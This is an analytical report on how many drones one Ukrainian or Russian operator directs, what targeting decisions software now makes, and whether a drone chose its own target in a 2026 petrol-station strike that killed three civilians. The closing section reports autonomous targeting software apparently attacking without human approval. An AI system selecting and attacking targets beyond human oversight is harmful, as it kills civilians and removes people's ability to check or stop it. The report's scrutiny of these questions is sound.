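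The number also depends on how much the pilot trusts the drones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator believes it can. They found that both of the most common models overestimated how many robots people managed, and that the gap between belief and actual ability explained part of the error. If a pilot checks each bomber twice on the way out, for one minute each time, he spends seven minutes of every half-hour cycle on it instead of five, and the number he can direct falls from six to four.

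*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a mathematical study, concludes the opposite, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the simple estimate. It also finds that the order in which a person serves the robots can change the maximum. The study's results are compatible with those of Perkins and colleagues because the operator in its calculations doesn't forget about a robot or check it needlessly. The calculations describe what good scheduling could achieve, but Perkins and colleagues' result is the better guide to an ordinary crew.

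### Drones that wait for their operator

Drones that can circle near the target make the timing less strict. If each target takes the operator two minutes and the drones can circle for ten, he can handle six that arrive together, because the last one waits ten minutes. If they can circle for only four minutes, he can handle only three. Waiting uses up battery and gives the enemy time to shoot, so an operator can't extend it at will.

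The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering has built a system called Pasika ("apiary") that uses this kind of waiting. David Hambling describes it in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (2025). The operator marks zones on a map and launches the FPV drones together or in sequence. The drones fly to their zones on their own and avoid each other. The operator can switch to any drone's video and controls, find a target and send that drone to attack it.

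An operator from the National Guard's 11th Brigade, call sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. This is plausible because the drones have already flown to the area when the assault begins. At two minutes per target, one operator could start six attacks in about 12 minutes. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact for each hand-flown drone, so a single pilot would have needed about an hour and a half for six.

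Hambling reports that users were working with small numbers of drones in November 2025. Sine's co-founder Andrii Chulyk described one operator managing "dozens" as a future aim. His colleague Andriy Zvirko claimed that Pasika had made operations three to five times more efficient, but didn't define efficiency. The claim is consistent with the small groups if he meant attacks per pilot, but would have little to do with how many drones one person can direct if he meant hits per drone.

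Sine also says that more than 100 manufacturers have integrated its modules or features of Pasika, and that hundreds of military units use its systems. Like Swarmer's mission totals, these figures don't measure how often one person directs several drones. The founders say Pasika is not an autonomous swarm, and Hambling's description supports them. The drones coordinate to avoid collisions, but the operator chooses each one's target, which makes it group control.

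### What target lock adds

Pasika's operators can also fit their drones with other companies' terminal guidance, which lets them switch to another drone before the first one hits its target.

A target lock at 500 metres saves only about 15 seconds of manual flying, and one at 2 km only about a minute. But the pilot can't break off during that time and come back later, as he can during a search. If he has to fly every final dive by hand, he can finish only one attack at a time, however many drones are waiting.

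Terminal guidance's effect on how many drones one person can direct depends on how long the operator takes to identify a target. The times in the table are invented but reasonable. Each drone flies by itself for six minutes. The operator then identifies a target and either flies the last minute by hand or spends five seconds locking on.

| Time to identify the target | Span with the last minute flown by hand | Span with target lock |
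|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 | 11 |
| 3 minutes | 2 | 2 |

The lock more than doubles the number of drones one operator can direct if the target is obvious or a reconnaissance crew has already found it. It makes almost no difference if the operator needs three minutes to work out whether the people beside a vehicle are soldiers. In that case, identification takes up three quarters of the operator's time when flying by hand and 97 percent with the lock.

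Once target lock is in use, the quickest way for one operator to direct even more drones is to spend less time looking at each target. A unit can do this without sacrificing care if other people identify the targets beforehand. It can also let software suggest targets, or accept hastier decisions. A high number of drones per operator could result from any of these.

Directing more drones also makes it harder for the operator to call off an attack. A working link helps him do that only if he keeps watching after he locks on. If he watches each drone until impact, he saves none of the last minute and can again direct only five drones, instead of the 11 in the table. If he moves on after five seconds, he may not be looking at a drone he should stop, even though its link still works.

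Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive by 2026, described attacks with and without this saving to the news agency AFP. In both, the system first sends several drones to an area by itself, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Then either human pilots carry out the attacks by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones attack them. If pilots fly the attacks, any number of drones can travel to the area together, but only as many can attack at once as there are pilots.

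### Cargo, reconnaissance and the last few minutes

Other missions divide the work in much the same way. In November 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Multi-drone control* (2026) that group control was already in use at the front for carrying supplies. The operator marks an area on the map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. One interface shows all the drones, and the operator switches between them with a click, taking manual control only in the final minutes.

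The ministry does not say how many drones each operator directs. It says the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, the "Da Vinci Wolves", doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. If the battalion had the same number of pilots and a shortage of pilots had been limiting deliveries, each pilot was handling about twice as many deliveries as before. But the battalion may also have received more drones or had better weather.

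Delivering cargo is easier than directing a strike. The drones deliver to the unit's own side, at places the crew knows before take-off, and a soldier on the ground can report if something is wrong. In the final minutes, the crew has to place the load but does not have to judge what is there. One person's ability to direct five deliveries would therefore be little evidence of how many attacks the same person could direct. The most similar kind of strike is an attack on a position that others have already found, such as a building or a firing point, and Hambling mentions that Pasika can automate such bombing runs.

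Chulyk told Oboronka that 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. In his example, a small Mavic quadcopter flies to an observation point, works for 30 to 40 minutes and returns. The pilot only turns the camera, so one person can run several drones at once.

One pilot can direct several drones as long as nobody expects him to watch every video feed closely. If someone has to study each drone's video for the whole 30 minutes, three drones still need three people watching, even though software does the flying. Those people may be analysts in a command post rather than pilots, in which case the number of drones per pilot rises but the number per person involved hardly changes.

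Ground robots have little neglect time, the time a robot can be left unattended, so the estimate for them stays close to one robot per operator. The Ukrainian company DevDroid told Oboronka that its robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link before an operator resumes control, because front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked.

### Rostec's ten drones

The largest exact number of drones per operator claimed for a strike is ten. In April 2026, Russia's state-owned defence group Rostec (2026) said that its technology lets one person control that many Supercam loitering munitions, which are winged drones that circle until they attack. Rostec had carried out a preliminary test against practice targets at a proving ground and said that testing would continue.

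According to Rostec, the drones circled over an area searching for targets. The first drone to detect one sent the data to the others, and a human operator confirmed the target before all the drones engaged it. A neural network recognised the targets, set the order of attack and chose one drone to record the result.

The operator made one decision about one target, and the software applied it to the whole group. The simple estimate doesn't apply here because it assumes the drones are independent. If confirming a target takes the operator two minutes, it takes two minutes whether five drones attack it or ten. Confirming ten separate targets would take him 20 minutes.

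So one operator can direct more drones without considering more targets. Auterion has demonstrated a similar arrangement with its Nemyx software. In a video the US Department of War released in January 2026, several FPV drones hit operator-selected targets in quick succession. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says the drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another automatically takes over. The Straits Times says this capability may already be in use in Ukraine, but cites no case.

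The claim comes from Rostec, which made the product and set the test conditions. Its statement does not cover how the drones performed under jamming or how often they found the wrong object. The claim is believable as a description of a test, because a single confirmation requires little of the operator, but it is not evidence that a Russian soldier has directed ten drones in combat.

### Operation Spiderweb's pilots

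In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four military airfields deep inside Russia with FPV drones that it had smuggled in and launched from containers. The operation often comes up in discussions of swarms because 117 drones took part and some used automated flight, and RUSI calls it "swarm-like".

The attack, however, appears to have used about one pilot per drone. In an address that evening, Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that 117 drones had taken part, "with a corresponding number of drone operators" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). Three weeks later, the head of the SBU, Vasyl Malyuk, said he had gathered the service's best drone operators at a control point. Each had a particular aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain with the route to it (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation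 Spiderweb'*, 2025).

Both men describe an operation with about one pilot per drone, though "corresponding" need not mean exactly 117, and a few pilots may have flown more than one drone in turn. If one person had been directing ten drones, they would have had good reason to boast about it.

The drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that let them stay on course when a pilot temporarily lost the signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). This gave each drone some neglect time, but the pilots used it to keep flying through gaps in a long-distance connection, not to fly a second drone. Militarnyi also concludes that the drones did not act as a swarm, and credits the operation's result to 18 months of planning.

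Spiderweb used 117 drones, the most of any case here, with only one per operator, the fewest of any case. An air force guarding against a similar attack has to prepare for that many drones, but the one-to-one ratio is the relevant figure for judging how far software has replaced pilots.

### The cases compared

| Case | Drones per operator | What still needs the operator | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
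| Swarmer | usually 3 | setting the zone, ordering the attack | combat use | The Wall Street Journal |
| Lasar's Group | up to 5 | lining up each strike | combat use | Euromaidan Press |
| Pasika | "small numbers" | choosing each target, then locking on or flying the attack | combat use | Hambling |
| The ministry's group control | — | the final minutes of each delivery | cargo flights at the front | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
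| Nemyx | several | selecting the target | demonstration | The Straits Times |
| Supercam group | 10 | confirming one target for the group | proving-ground test | Rostec |
| Operation Spiderweb | about 1 | flying to an assigned aircraft | combat use | President of Ukraine, Interfax-Ukraine |

A dash means that the source gives no figure.

In the combat cases with more than one drone per operator, the software is used mostly during the flight to the target. The highest numbers of drones per operator come from systems in which the operator makes one decision for several drones, and the only combat-zone evidence for those systems comes from Swarmer. Swarmer's test with 25 drones involved the largest group, but it may not have involved 25 targets, or any.

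RUSI cites a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, but says one person can now control 100. Both figures can be reasonable because they describe different tasks. Someone who directs 100 drones for an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is plenty if the drones only have to follow a route and avoid each other, but very little for deciding whether to attack something.

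### Doubts about swarms and savings

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told AFP in May 2026 that drone swarms were "completely overrated" and attracted attention because they made good science fiction. He thinks developers should make each drone more autonomous instead of concentrating on groups. His company sells guidance for single drones, so one would expect him to say this and Swarmer to disagree.

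Ukrainian officials with no commercial stake were also cautious. Andriy Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said that swarm projects existed but were "not yet large-scale". Danylo Tsvok, who directs the defence ministry's AI centre, said they were in the test phase. RUSI likewise finds no use of swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, and prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls coordinated drones a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with any of these judgements.

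Some of the disagreement comes from how "swarm" is defined. Lasar's Group can fly a raid with four fewer pilots without its bombers exchanging messages, and the officials would probably not count that as a swarm. Sharing one pilot among several drones was therefore probably more common by late 2026 than the officials' statements about swarms suggest, though no published figure shows how common.

The network between the drones may also limit the size of a group before the operator's attention does. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in early 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because it is hard for so many drones to share data.

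The most practical objection comes from Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade, the unit that tried out TFL-1. In August 2026 he warned against autonomy for its own sake. His example was launching drones automatically from ground robots, which he said creates technical problems and needs more people. The drone pilot may have less to do, but somebody has to drive the robot into position, load it, keep both machines working and fetch the robot when it breaks down. A unit that tries this could report more drones per pilot and still need more soldiers for each attack.

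## What does the operator still decide in each strike?

In most of the strikes described so far, a person decides where the drones go and gives the order to attack. Software now does much of the flying, and in Swarmer's missions it also chooses which drone attacks and when. Published accounts conflict on whether Swarmer's operator approves a specific target or anything the drones find in a zone. A person who has approved an attack often can't stop it afterwards.

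### Seven decisions

A strike involves at least seven decisions: where to search, what the object is, whether to attack it, which drone to send, when to attack, whether to stop, and whether to strike again. An operator can make several of them by flipping one switch. When Lipa released the Bumblebee at Borysivka, he decided which object to attack, which drone to use and when to attack, but other people had already helped to find and check the target.

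| Decision | FPV drone flown by hand | FPV drone with target lock | Waiting group, such as Pasika | Swarmer strike on a zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | command post and crew | command post and crew | operator marks zones | operator sets the zone |
| What the object is | pilot and navigator | pilot and navigator, sometimes with software labels | operator | accounts conflict: crew or software |
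| Whether to attack | crew | pilot, by locking on | operator, for each target | operator, for one target or for the whole zone |
| Which drone | crew | crew | operator | software |
| When | pilot | pilot, by choosing when to lock on | operator | software |
| Whether to stop | pilot, while the link works | pilot, while the link works | operator, while the link works | — |
| Whether to strike again | command post and crew | command post and crew | operator | — |

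A dash means that published accounts leave the matter open.

Even a pilot who flies by hand doesn't make all seven decisions. The command post often picks the target, and the pilot may dive where the navigator tells him to without seeing the target himself. Software therefore changes a process in which several people each had part of the information, rather than replacing one well-informed person.

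Of the two decisions that Swarmer's software clearly makes, when to strike matters more than which drone to use. The timing can matter a great deal because people may arrive or leave in the minutes between the order and the bombs. Which of two similar bombers attacks first makes little difference to the soldiers in a trench.

### One target or anything in the zone?

Under target authorisation, the operator approves an attack on one particular trench, truck or other object. Under area authorisation, the operator approves attacks on anything that fits a description inside a marked zone, such as any tank in a given field, and doesn't need to have seen the object the drone attacks.

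In the Pasika system, the operator authorises each target by choosing it. Target lock on a single FPV drone is also a form of target authorisation, provided the pilot recognises what he has marked.

The Wall Street Journal's phrase about Swarmer, a "command to engage when it is spotted", could mean that the operator approves each target after the drones find it, or that the operator orders them at the start to attack whatever they find. The company's assurance in the same article that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger also fits either reading, because an operator who gives the order at the start has made a decision, but before knowing what it will apply to.

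Mezha says the command comes at the beginning of the mission, which would be area authorisation. The Decoder says the operator authorises the attack after someone or something has identified the target. The Economist, reprinted by The Straits Times, says the operator finds the target with the scout drone, but this may be another interpretation of the Journal's wording.

Swarmer's executives have since described both kinds of authorisation. Alex Fink described two modes to AFP in May 2026. In one, operators select the targets for the drones, which is target authorisation. According to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, he also said that the technology could not yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target".

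*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) relays an example from Serhii Kupriienko, now Swarmer's global chief executive, in which ten drones are assigned to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in a designated area. He compared this to a "kill box", a NATO term for an area in which forces may attack targets without further coordination. He said that the person who assigns the task is responsible for ensuring that no civilians are there, and that the drones follow priorities that people have set.

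This is area authorisation, and it is hard to reconcile with Fink's statement. Software that searches for tanks has to decide whether each object is a tank, which is a large part of deciding whether it is a valid target. But Kupriienko introduced the example with "imagine", so it isn't a report of an actual mission.

Fink's account makes it more likely that a person recognised the target in most of the trench attacks of 2024 and 2025. But Kupriienko's example suggests that the company considers area authorisation an acceptable use of its product, and published sources don't rule out that some units already use it that way.

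The difference between the two also depends on the size of the zone. A strip of 200 by 50 metres around a trench already on the crew's map covers one hectare. One look from above may show everything in it, so approving the strip is close to approving the trench. A square with 2 km sides covers 400 hectares and could include farms and roads, so approving it leaves most of the choice to the software.

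How long an approval lasts also matters, because civilians can enter a zone after the operator has carefully checked it and before a drone attacks. A car travelling at 60 km/h, for example, covers 10 km in ten minutes.

Kupriienko likened the responsibility to that of someone who fires artillery or Grad rockets into an area. In both cases, the person must check the area first. Rockets endanger everyone near the point of impact, while a drone that recognises targets correctly would spare a farmer there. But a drone would steer towards his tractor if it mistook it for a tank.

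### How judgment can thin

With either kind of authorisation, a person can formally keep the decision to attack while having less and less to base it on.

One cause is that the crew may have fewer views of the target. A hand-flown attack often provides two, while Swarmer's usual group has a single scout. If its camera shows warm shapes in a ditch at night, the planner, navigator and operator may all be relying on the same poor picture, which makes them a weaker check than two people with different pictures.

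When software marks possible targets, the operator may only check whether it has labeled a vehicle correctly, instead of working out for himself what is in the scene. This can be faster and more accurate when the software is good, but he may stop looking for signs of who is in the vehicle, which the label doesn't show.

One approval can also cover several attacks. After the first pass over a trench, the soldiers may be dead, wounded or gone, and an operator who looked again might decide a second pass was pointless or wrong. It is unclear from published accounts whether the bombers wait for a new order before the second pass. If the software replaces a bomber that runs low on battery, the replacement attacks later than planned, under the original approval. In Rostec's test, one confirmation released all ten drones.

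The last cause is a shortage of time, which gets worse when several drones need a decision at once.

### Four approvals in one minute

Suppose one operator has four FPV drones with target lock circling near a road. Four vehicles leave a wood together, and he has to lock on to each within 60 seconds or it will get away. He needs 20 seconds to study a vehicle properly and 5 seconds to lock on and switch to the next drone's video. A drone hits 15 seconds after the lock. These numbers are assumed.

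| What he does | Time to study each vehicle | Vehicles approved in time | Watching when the first drone hits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| studies properly, then moves on | 20 seconds | 2 | no |
| studies properly, then watches until impact | 20 seconds | 1 | yes |
| divides the minute equally | 10 seconds | 4 | no |

If the operator studies each of the four vehicles properly, at least two get away. To attack all four, he has to halve the time he spends on each. Either way, he formally approves every attack.

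Mistakes can grow faster than the number of attacks. Suppose 5 percent of an operator's approvals are wrong when he looks at each vehicle for 20 seconds, and 10 percent are wrong when he looks for 10 seconds. Two approvals after 20-second looks then produce 0.1 mistakes on average, and four after 10-second looks produce 0.4. The expected number of wrong attacks quadruples because he approves twice as many vehicles at twice the error rate.

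The operator could save time by studying the first vehicle and assuming that the rest belong to the same convoy. This is sensible for a column of tanks but dangerous on a road that civilians also use to leave the area.

A second person would solve most of the problem. If each person takes two vehicles, they can study each of the four for the full 20 seconds and lock on to the last after 50 seconds. The unit would then need two people instead of one for four drones, which reduces the saving in personnel.

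### Does automation give the operator more time to look?

There is a good case that automating the flying helps the pilot decide whether to attack. A pilot who flies by hand has to make that decision while holding the drone steady, avoiding branches and coping with a failing video feed. CSIS lists fatigue and stress among the reasons Ukraine wants more autonomy. If software flies the drone, the pilot can use that time to study the target, and if the drone can circle, he can wait for a better view. Software may also highlight a person or vehicle he has overlooked.

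At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober could concentrate on checking the target while the computer flew the dive, but they had only one drone to manage.

Whether automation improves judgment therefore depends on how a unit uses the time saved. If automation saves an operator one minute of flying per strike and he still has one drone, he can spend that minute examining the target. But if his commander gives him four more drones, he may spend it on the next target instead. Lasar's Group has pilots who direct up to five bombers.

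In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) makes a related argument about systems that recommend targets. The law permits armies to attack enemy forces but doesn't require them to attack all of them, and armies leave many alone partly because they lack the means. That limit weakens if software finds 50 lawful targets a day where people found 100 a year. The argument is theoretical and he offers no data, but it could also apply to drone units, since Watling met operators in Ukraine who could see far more targets than they could hit. Group control would let them hit more, including some that a busier crew would have judged not worth attacking.

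### Experiments on trust in software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. In recent experiments, soldiers and cadets showed less automation bias than many critics of military AI expect.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

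In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, including trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, according to the study's statistical model.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. But only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that they rejected nearly all of the correct advice. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right, so it is weak evidence of aversion to AI advice.

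Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. In two experiments, 2,015 military personnel used a replica of a real system that helps choose targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

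An Australian experiment came closest to what a drone pilot sees. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer cadets short videos of a person who took out a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. In 2024, 54 cadets each watched 12 clear videos, and another 27 each watched 12 darker, blurred ones.

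The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions. Video quality mattered more: correct decisions fell from 77.6 percent with clear video to 69.4 percent with poor video. One oddly shaped camera caused most of the errors. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision in the clear videos was 94 percent when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 percent when the person held that camera. Cadets therefore shot at the person filming about two thirds of the time. Most remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

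A person can badly misjudge a drone strike's target even without bad advice from software, which limits the argument that keeping a human in charge prevents mistakes.

Earlier work found much stronger deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which random AI feedback reduced the accuracy of participants' decisions by about 20 percent. Participants were more likely to change their minds when their first answer was wrong, and they were initially less confident in those answers.

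The results are easier to reconcile if people resist bad advice mainly when they can see for themselves that it is bad. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could verify the answer. The Australian cadets said that labels influenced them more when the video was poor. The effect on their accuracy was not significant, but with only 27 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. FPV pilots often have a noisy, low-resolution picture, so the most reassuring figures come from better conditions than theirs.

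The experiments also presented one decision at a time, and no one would die if a participant decided too slowly or too hastily. They are good evidence that trained people don't automatically obey software, but they provide little evidence about how an operator handles four approvals due in a minute.

### Experiments on supervising many drones

By contrast, most experiments with several drones left out the decision to attack. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour.

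Changing the number of drones by two or four from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people did worse than those whose previous clip had shown a group of the same size. A jump that large would be unusual in Ukraine, where reported groups have had three to eight drones. But the task was much simpler than a strike, and Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

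In American field tests in mock towns at military training sites, one commander directed more than 100 vehicles by selecting prepared "plays", much as a quarterback does, according to Oregon State University. The commanders reported their workload every ten minutes. According to IEEE Spectrum, they became overloaded mostly when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available, and the number of vehicles mattered less than researchers had assumed.

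That is encouraging for the flying, but the tests measured whether commanders were overloaded, not whether they would have noticed a civilian beside a target. An operator who approves a whole zone could have a light workload because he looks at none of the targets.

Cummings and Mitchell's older simulation did include orders to fire, and participants sometimes forgot to give them. Forgetting such an order spares the target, but when an operator forgets to check on a drone that is already attacking, the attack continues.

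### When nobody can stop the attack

CSIS reports that in Ukrainian practice, operators can override autonomous functions, but they can't do so once a drone locked onto a target has lost its link.

Designers can't easily make a drone that both resists jamming and lets its pilot call off an attack at any moment. If the drone breaks off unless it receives a fresh confirmation every few seconds, a jammer near the target would defeat every attack. A drone that needs no confirmation can keep going, but its pilot can't call it back during jamming. Crews could choose between the two depending on the target. They might accept being unable to stop the drone when attacking a truck on an open road far from houses, but near a village they could require a working link until impact or not attack at all.

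With a group of drones, the link is only part of the difficulty. According to Kryzhanivska, Kupriienko said that a person can intervene if something goes wrong with one drone, but that with a swarm, intervention "becomes impossible". He concluded that developers have to prepare the system for many kinds of failure in advance. He didn't explain why intervention becomes impossible, but the most likely reason is that a swarm makes too many decisions too quickly for one person to follow.

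Software that divides tasks among drones could make stopping an attack harder still. If the operator calls back bomber A because he has seen a child near the trench, the software may send bomber B instead, as it would if A's battery were low. To prevent the attack, his order would have to cancel the target for the whole group and reach every drone. Swarmer hasn't said whether its software works this way.

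Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. The times above support this. A lock at 500 metres leaves the pilot about 15 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and react, even with a perfect link. Most of the useful control therefore comes earlier, when someone sets the zone, the type of target, the time limit and the number of drones. But whoever sets these limits can't foresee every car that might arrive later, so an abort button is still worth having.

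The experience may also be hard on operators. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms, describes how a constant flow of information can give them an exaggerated sense of control. If jamming then cuts the flow, they feel powerless when they most need to act. They can also feel remorse about an outcome even when they have broken no rule and nobody holds them responsible.

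### What developers and soldiers say they want

Fink told AFP, "We want the humans to be in charge." Kupriienko told a Ukrainian interviewer, "Our goal is to replace all UAV operators." Both statements come from Swarmer, and they may be compatible, because the company could replace every pilot and still leave the choice of target to a commander. Kupriienko says the aim is to relieve people of micromanagement, not of responsibility. But his kill-box example shows how much that commander might leave to the software.

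Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told AFP that his company was focusing on "massively scalable full autonomy", and he counts target selection as part of autonomy. Nazar Bigun, whose company makes the Underdog module, is less comfortable with his work. "I think we created the monster," he told The New York Times, but he continues because he believes Ukraine needs the work to survive.

The armed forces talk more about saving their own people, which Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, called the main purpose of swarms. CSIS found that the military's long-term aim is to automate everything from intelligence gathering onwards and limit human input to the decision to engage. A person would still make that decision, but would depend on software for nearly everything they knew about the target.

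A captain in the brigade that flew the Borysivka attack thought such systems were a long way off. He compared the work ahead to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building and said developers were still on the first floor. He was assessing the technology, which is a separate question from what people should let machines do.

These are statements of intent, and several of the speakers sell the systems or need them. The statements aren't evidence of how carefully operators look before they approve an attack.

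### The missing figures

No published report on these systems records how often operators refuse a target, abort an attack or misidentify an object, or how many civilians the attacks have harmed. Jajcay counted the missions his team declined, but the reasons he gives are weather, faults and interference, not doubts about the target.

A refusal rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If operators reject 2 percent of the targets that software proposes, the software may be excellent, or the operators may be approving almost everything without a proper look. To tell which, someone would have to review the recordings and count how many of the approved targets were wrong. If 1 in 200 were wrong, the low refusal rate would be reassuring, but if 1 in 10 were, the operators would be missing most of the software's mistakes.

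Units already keep video of many strikes because they need it to claim points for confirmed kills. They could use the same recordings to measure the time between the first clear view of a target and the order to attack, and to compare crews who direct one drone with crews who direct several. Aborted attacks would need a separate record, since crews earn no points for them.

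## Has a drone in this war chosen its own target?

A drone has probably chosen its own target in this war, although nobody has published conclusive proof from a particular attack. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. In August 2026, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had found evidence that a drone flew without a pilot and selected its final target with onboard software. Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukrainian drones also selected targets themselves in tests in occupied Crimea. A Ukrainian manufacturer claims an even earlier case, in which ten drones killed two Russian soldiers in about 2024.

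### What would count as proof

To prove that a drone chose its own target, an investigator has to show that no person marked the object, either before launch or over a live link. The investigator also has to show that the software selected it, for instance by recognising a truck, and did not just fly to a programmed point. Recovered hardware, logs or onboard video must show that this happened on the flight in question, because a drone that can select targets may also fly missions in which a person selects them.

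Video of a hit can't show whether a drone chose its own target. A dive onto a fuel tank looks the same whether a pilot steered by hand, locked on and let the drone steer itself, or programmed the tank's position the day before, or whether software found the tank. A sudden change of target isn't proof either. In January 2024, a Lancet hit a pile of debris that nobody had picked, but its software had most likely lost track of the marked vehicle.

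The best evidence would be a log from the drone's computer that listed each object the software detected, the one it attacked and any command it received. A hit on a moving target would also be strong evidence if the drone had no link to an operator. A train at 60 km/h travels 20 km during a 20-minute flight, so nobody could have programmed its exact position before launch. A drone without recognition software could still hit a fixed target such as a warehouse.

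A missing antenna helps rule out a remote pilot only if investigators also rule out fibre-optic control, which needs no antenna. A fibre-optic drone leaves a spool in the wreckage and a long glass fibre along its flight path, so this is fairly easy to check.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. Depending on the version, it carries up to 5 kg of explosives over 30–60 km, according to 24 Kanal.

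The drone flew in a group of about six. The Insider reports that operators had directed it to a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick the exact target. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their injuries.

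Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times' article, lists the evidence. None of the drones in the group was transmitting a radio signal. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. On one unencrypted module, experts found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

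The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering. The computer is much weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because it can do many jobs. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The terrain pictures don't establish that the drone chose its target either, since a drone can use them to reach a programmed point.

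The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a point on a map would not need to recognise propane tanks. But the software could have been correcting only the last few metres of a flight towards a tank that somebody had already picked from a satellite picture. To rule that out, investigators would have to publish how the program used what it recognised.

It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes the unencrypted module to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says experts found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

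Some of the AI-equipped drones had failed to explode and were largely intact, so their computers would have been easier to read. If the code came from one of those, the fatal drone probably ran the same software, because drones in one wave are likely to share a design. That inference is reasonable, but a log from the fatal flight would be stronger evidence.

The crash also makes it unclear whether the software had selected a target before the explosion. Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* ("The first such attack in Ukraine?") describes the drone descending sharply and hitting a wall as it tried to fly over the station. It could have been diving at a tank or still heading for a programmed point.

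### How much did the software choose?

Vadym Kushnikov, a specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast warned of a future in which machines decide to attack, as in the film *The Terminator*.

Both descriptions can fit the same drone. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to look for, which would make this a small-scale case of area authorisation. If three tanks stood there, the software could choose between them, but if there was only one, it only had to find it. Either way, no person approved that particular tank unless someone had marked it beforehand.

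Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians. She said the Nvidia module was the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Bondar's wording is safer, because operators had sent the drone to the station. The software was apparently looking for tanks, so the three people it killed were probably not its selected target.

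Neither Meduza nor The Insider includes a Russian response. In May, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had said that Russian forces strike only military or "near-military" sites, according to Rambler. He was answering questions about attacks on Kyiv, so his statement doesn't confirm or deny anything about this drone.

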